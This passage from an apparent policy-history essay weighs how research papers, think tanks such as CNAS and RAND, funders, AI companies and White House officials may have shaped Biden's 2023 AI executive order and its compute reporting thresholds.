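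New York came closer to restricting releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this prohibition, kept the duties to publish and report, and placed a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York's legislature, unlike Biden, had the legal power to forbid a release, and it still dropped the prohibition. Political resistance would therefore probably have made a strong federal rule difficult even if the president had not needed Congress.

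The federal order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 stated that its voluntary review of models created no licensing, permitting or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying that it could have hurt American competitiveness. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warned that even the voluntary review could make companies that rely on a new model wait up to 30 days longer for it.

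Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that no federal agency had "clear authority to step in when something goes wrong", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*. She wanted the largest companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and answer to federal and state regulators who could enforce the rules.

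## People, drafts and rival sources

Officials could have picked up the ideas in either paper without reading the published version, by hearing them from an author, seeing a draft, or taking advice from someone who had reached the same conclusions separately. Many of the authors worked for companies that signed the July commitments. Think tanks were also sending the White House their own proposals, some of which were closer to the order than either paper was.

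### Authors at the companies that signed

Thirteen of the evaluation paper's 21 authors and seven of the regulation paper's 24 worked for companies that joined the commitments in July 2023.

| July signatory | Authors of the evaluation paper | Authors of the regulation paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Google DeepMind) | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 1 |
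| Amazon, Inflection and Meta | 0 | 0 |

Jade Leung of OpenAI and Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind worked on both papers, so the table covers 18 people.

OpenAI's part in the regulation paper went beyond its four authors. In their note on contributions, Anderljung and colleagues credited three people with writing, research, convening and setting the paper's direction: Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. Yonadav Shavit gave Harvard as his affiliation but did his work as a contractor for OpenAI. Anthropic had no author on the regulation paper, but its co-founder Jack Clark gave feedback.

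Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, four of the seven July signatories, therefore had staff who knew the regulation paper's ideas. An author could have passed an idea to a colleague who dealt with the White House, and the idea could have entered the commitments without any official reading the paper.

The comparative definition in the commitments gives this theory little support. If the authors were advising their employers' negotiators, the negotiators either ignored the paper's main definition or heard from the authors who preferred a comparative one. On testing, the companies probably also influenced the papers, because the authors knew what their employers already did and could propose more of it.

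### Who saw the drafts

Anderljung and colleagues held a workshop on a draft of the regulation paper, but they did not say when it took place or whether any officials came. The paper's 24 authors thanked 34 other people for feedback on its ideas but did not give those people's employers.

A comment written for the White House is better evidence of when the draft was circulating. In May 2023, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for advice on national AI priorities. Three researchers at CNAS, the Washington think tank, replied with a paper on frontier models, *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023). Tim Fist also co-wrote the regulation paper.

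CNAS published the comment on 20 July, two weeks after the regulation paper came out on 6 July. Fist and colleagues probably wrote much of it before the paper's release, since they call the paper "forthcoming" and give a compute figure "as of June 2023". They were probably citing an earlier draft, because they name O'Keefe as the first author and the published version lists Anderljung first.

Some of the regulation paper's ideas may therefore have reached the White House before the paper was public. That would have made little difference to the commitments, which were probably well advanced by late June, but more to the order, which Biden was still reviewing in late October.

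The evaluation paper's ideas had circulated for longer. Its acknowledgments mention a workshop on dangerous capability evaluations in February 2023, three months before publication. Officials negotiating with Google, OpenAI or Anthropic that spring could have heard about such tests from the companies before the paper came out.

### Links between authors and officials

The regulation paper lists no government employer for any author, but one author may have worked at the White House not long before. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who became Biden's special adviser on AI, described his time there in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025. He recalled a small group that arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power was central to AI: Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan, Teddy Collins and himself.

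The regulation paper's authors include Tantum Collins, who gave a research network at Harvard as his affiliation. He and Teddy Collins may be the same person, but the interview does not establish this, and Buchanan did not say when Teddy Collins left the White House. If they are, one of the paper's authors had worked beside Biden's future AI adviser. He could have told his former colleagues about the paper, but he could equally have brought their ideas about computing power to it.

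Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another author, had a more formal connection. He sat on the president's council of science advisers, which devoted two meetings to AI before Biden signed the order, according to Fortune (2023). Horvitz could have raised the paper's ideas there, but his membership doesn't show that he did.

Anderljung and colleagues also cited a 2021 report by Buchanan and others on how language models could change disinformation. They used it to support their second example of a dangerous capability, persuasive disinformation. That is the only one of their four examples missing from the order's definition, so the citation doesn't explain any of the overlap between the two lists.

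Fist and colleagues cited a different report, published in 2020 by Buchanan and others, on automating cyberattacks. The order's definition does include cyberattacks. Buchanan had worked on cyber operations before he turned to AI, so he would have known about that danger without either paper.

### Where the White House learned about compute

Buchanan said he became convinced of the importance of computing power between 2018 and 2020. In the summer of 2020 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He thought the strongest technical evidence was a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves with more computing power, data and parameters. He saw OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year, as further evidence that large investments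 would pay off.

Anderljung and colleagues relied on the same research. In an appendix on scaling laws, they reproduced a graph from the 2020 paper to show that more compute reliably reduces a model's errors in predicting text. They and the White House therefore had a common source for the belief that compute matters, published three years before the regulation paper.

The White House had also acted on that belief. Buchanan's group spent 2021 and 2022 putting in place export controls on advanced chips for China. Officials had to write technical limits as numbers, and Buchanan said some of the first numbers needed changing. When the administration turned to AI models in 2023, it already had people used to regulating computing power with numerical thresholds.

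Buchanan recalled that many in his group had written about computing power in 2019 and 2020, and that "the theory was worked out long before" the government acted. Officials with this background could have thought of a compute threshold themselves. This weakens the argument that, because few other published works recommended such a threshold, the regulation paper was a probable source.

They would still have needed to move from export controls, which limit the chips a company may sell abroad, to asking developers to report on models they trained at home, as the order did. They could have got that idea from the regulation paper or from several other proposals published that summer. Buchanan was also recalling events years later, and he had an interest in showing that he had been right early. But his account of when he formed his views is fairly reliable, because his 2020 article is on record.

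### What officials have said about the drafting

Most public accounts of how the order began concern ChatGPT rather than research papers. In March 2023, Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show him what AI could do, so the White House was already interested in the subject two months before the evaluation paper came out. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, wrote that the order "all happened because ChatGPT had stunned the world". That is a good explanation of why Biden wanted an order, but it doesn't explain how the order defined the models it covered.

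Barack Obama was also involved, according to an NBC News report relayed by TheBlaze. He and Biden discussed AI by phone in June 2023 and agreed that the aim was to get its benefits while limiting its risks. Biden then asked Obama to consult with his staff, and Obama kept in touch with Jeff Zients, who ran the White House staff, Zients's deputy Bruce Reed, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. The report says he also helped with preparations for the companies' voluntary commitments. Aides to the two presidents supplied this information, and they had reason to present both men as closely engaged.

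Obama's involvement helps date the negotiations over the commitments. The White House met AI executives in May, and by 21 July it had consulted 20 other governments, so the serious bargaining was most likely between May and early July. Only the evaluation paper came out early enough in that period to have much chance of directly influencing the commitments.

Biden's Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned technology executives and civil society advocates at several others. He went through the order with his aides in the Oval Office on 26 October, four days before he signed it. Fortune reported that the meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70. Reed said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone".

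Buchanan discussed the order's origins in December 2024 at CSIS, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *International AI Policy* (2024). Someone on an earlier panel had said that the order and a later memorandum on national security read as if different administrations had written them. Buchanan replied that the same people had written both. He said the order made much of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* more concrete. The White House science office had published the blueprint, a non-binding statement of principles, before ChatGPT came out.

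The blueprint is a plausible source for much of the order, including its provisions on healthcare, hiring and housing, but an unlikely one for the reporting rules on large models. Buchanan called the blueprint "big picture" and said the order covered some national security, "but not a ton".

He also told CSIS that the administration had tried to take a light touch, setting standards instead of regulating. He compared this to the early railways, where safety standards reduced accidents and let trains go faster. "Frontier AI Regulation", by contrast, predicted that governments would eventually have to enforce safety standards. If Buchanan's description is right, officials might have borrowed a definition or a threshold from the paper without accepting its main conclusion.

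But Buchanan was speaking six weeks before Donald Trump, who had promised to revoke the order, returned to office. Buchanan hoped the new administration would keep much of the order's content, which gave him a reason to play down anything that sounded like regulation.

None of these accounts identifies who wrote the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model or where its wording came from. No drafter appears to have publicly confirmed or denied that either paper was a source. Early drafts could settle the question, but under presidential records law the public generally cannot request them until five years after a president leaves office, which for Biden is January 2030.

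### The think-tank comment

In several respects, the order's reporting section is closer to the CNAS comment than to the regulation paper. Fist and colleagues proposed that the government develop technical thresholds with expert help and keep them flexible as the technology changed. The order gave both tasks to the Secretary of Commerce.

Fist and colleagues also suggested two kinds of threshold, one in total operations for trained models and one in operations per second for computing clusters. The order contains both, but the regulation paper has no figure for clusters. Fist and colleagues wanted the government to track the data centres that could train frontier models efficiently.

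For models, they suggested a threshold of about 10²⁷ "bit operations", a unit from the rules on chip exports. This unit takes account of the size of the numbers involved, so that one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations. Developers commonly train AI with 16-bit numbers and sometimes with 8-bit ones. In ordinary operations, the suggested threshold would be:

10²⁷ / 16 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ for 16-bit numbers

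10²⁷ / 8 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ for 8-bit numbers

The order's figure of 10²⁶ lies between the two. Fist and colleagues estimated that training a model at their threshold would cost around $100 million, about the same as the regulation paper's estimate for 10²⁶ operations. A drafter who had read only the comment could have converted its figure and rounded it to 10²⁶. The comment's use of an export-control unit also shows that people were already considering measures of computation not limited to floating-point arithmetic, which may help explain why the order also counts integer operations.

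The comment also proposed checks on customers who use large amounts of computing power, citing a January 2021 executive order on the misuse of American cloud services. The 2023 order's rules for foreign customers are narrower, and officials could have developed them from the 2021 order without reading the comment.

The order's wording also slightly resembles that of Fist and colleagues, who warned that AI could "lower the barrier to entry for non-state actors". The order's interim testing list refers to barriers to entry for biological weapons and to non-state actors. However, both phrases are common in writing about national security, and the July commitments had already mentioned barriers to entry.

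The comment also brought the evaluation paper's ideas to the White House. Fist and colleagues adapted Shevlane and colleagues' list of what makes a good test of extreme risk, and recommended testing throughout a model's life. They also repeated the evaluation paper's warning against training models to pass tests. The order's wording on red-teaming does not reflect that warning.

The order also left out the comment's most ambitious proposals. Fist and colleagues wanted Congress to create a regulator for frontier AI and require a licence to deploy a frontier model, and ideally to develop one. The licence would have applied above a compute threshold that might rise over time. This omission is weak evidence against influence, as is the omission of the regulation paper's similar proposals.

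Officials may have drawn on the comment rather than the regulation paper. Because Fist helped write both, that would still support the theory that the paper's authors influenced the order. The comment went directly to a White House office that had asked for advice, so officials had more reason to read it than an academic paper. But the office could have received similar advice from others, and no public evidence shows that the people drafting the reporting section read the comment.

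### RAND

A Politico investigation in December 2023 credited RAND, a research organisation, with helping to draft the order. No news investigation has credited any other outside body with doing so. According to DailyAI's summary, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), RAND had "a critical role" in drafting the order, which included comprehensive reporting requirements. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, replied that RAND exists to research important current topics and share the results.

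Hiday's statement fits either a large role or a small one. An organisation that shares research might send officials a memo, comment on a draft or supply whole paragraphs, and RAND would be an author of the text only if it had supplied paragraphs.

Jason Matheny, who led RAND while officials were working on the order in 2023, had earlier brought Biden's AI adviser, Buchanan, into government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to trace Matheny's career. He founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. During that time he hired Buchanan from CSET to help develop the administration's AI policies.

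If Politico was right, RAND's involvement explains how detailed proposals from outside government could have reached the drafters, which the papers do not explain. RAND would also be a natural source for reporting duties designed around national security. Its involvement does less to explain the order's phrase about "deception or obfuscation", because the reported account of RAND's role does not cover the wording of the definition.

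The two explanations can both be true. RAND's researchers could have read the regulation paper, and officials might then have used its ideas without knowing where they came from. RAND may also have drawn independently on the same earlier research on compute. Matheny had publicly supported licensing, so his advice could have resembled the paper's even if he had never seen the paper.

RAND's involvement explains the reporting provisions better than either paper does. Journalists reported that RAND took part in the drafting, whereas the case for the papers depends on similarities that could have several other causes. The evidence for RAND's influence would be stronger if a drafter had described on the record what it contributed.

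### The funders

Several of the people and organisations discussed here had ties to Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding. In October 2023, the month Biden signed the order, it gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, part of it for research to inform policymakers about emerging technology, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023).

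Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the RAND gift. Anderljung and colleagues thanked him, among others, for feedback. DailyAI's summary of the Politico report linked the order to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many people in it worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

Critics saw this as a way for rich donors and companies to steer policy. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about researchers who had joined government under arrangements like Buchanan's. He claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside to advance an "anti-competitive agenda".

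Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so the foundation did not ultimately pay for his work in the White House. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had hired AI experts this way.

The newspaper cautioned that these ties do not show that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. The October gift to RAND also came too late to have funded most of any work it did on the order, though Open Philanthropy had also supported RAND in April.

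Cruz's charge also does not fit the reporting rules well, because their high thresholds spared almost all small competitors. His objection would have applied more to a licensing system, but the order did not create one. AI companies also wanted different things. The chip controls that Buchanan worked on restricted Nvidia's sales, while Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep them.

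The shared funding is more useful as evidence that the ideas had a common source. Researchers, think tanks and officials who know one another and depend on the same foundation are likely to discuss the same ideas and read the same drafts. If the regulation paper, RAND and Buchanan all favoured using compute to identify risky models, they should not count as three independent sources. An idea that appears in both the paper and the order may have reached the order's drafters through any of these people.

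### The companies

AI companies had their own reasons to support some government action. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress in May 2023 that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Keegan (2023), in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*, wrote that some executives had practically begged for regulation and surveys showed most Americans wanted it too. Biden would therefore have had political reasons to act even if no researcher had written about frontier models.

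Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency, and the order did not provide one. The companies may have got less regulation than they sought, or they may have got what they wanted, having asked for strict rules to look responsible while expecting only mild ones. The order is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right.

Altman's testimony is not an independent rival to the regulation paper, because two of the three people who did most to write and direct the paper worked for him. They may have developed their ideas on licensing with colleagues who were preparing OpenAI's public position, or the paper and the testimony may have drawn on the same internal discussions.

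The companies' interests explain the voluntary commitments better than they explain the order, because any of the seven firms could resist a promise it disliked in the July text, while Biden could sign the order without their consent.

### Who has claimed credit

The authors' public claims are modest. In a January 2024 Lawfare article, Anderljung and Korinek wrote that they and their co-authors had "introduced the term" frontier AI models in the regulation paper, though the paper actually gave a new definition to an older term. They wanted stricter regulation and had an interest in making the paper look important, but they presented the July commitments as part of "a growing global consensus" about the most advanced systems and did not say that their paper had led to them.

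That restraint is only slight evidence against a large and visible influence, because some authors who advise governments avoid taking credit in public so that officials will keep consulting them.

The term "frontier AI" eventually caught on in the White House. In a December 2024 interview with Buchanan, Gregory Allen of CSIS said he thought the administration had "embraced" it, and Buchanan used it freely in his answers. By then the British government, AI companies and much of the press had been using the term for more than a year, so Buchanan could have picked it up from any of them.
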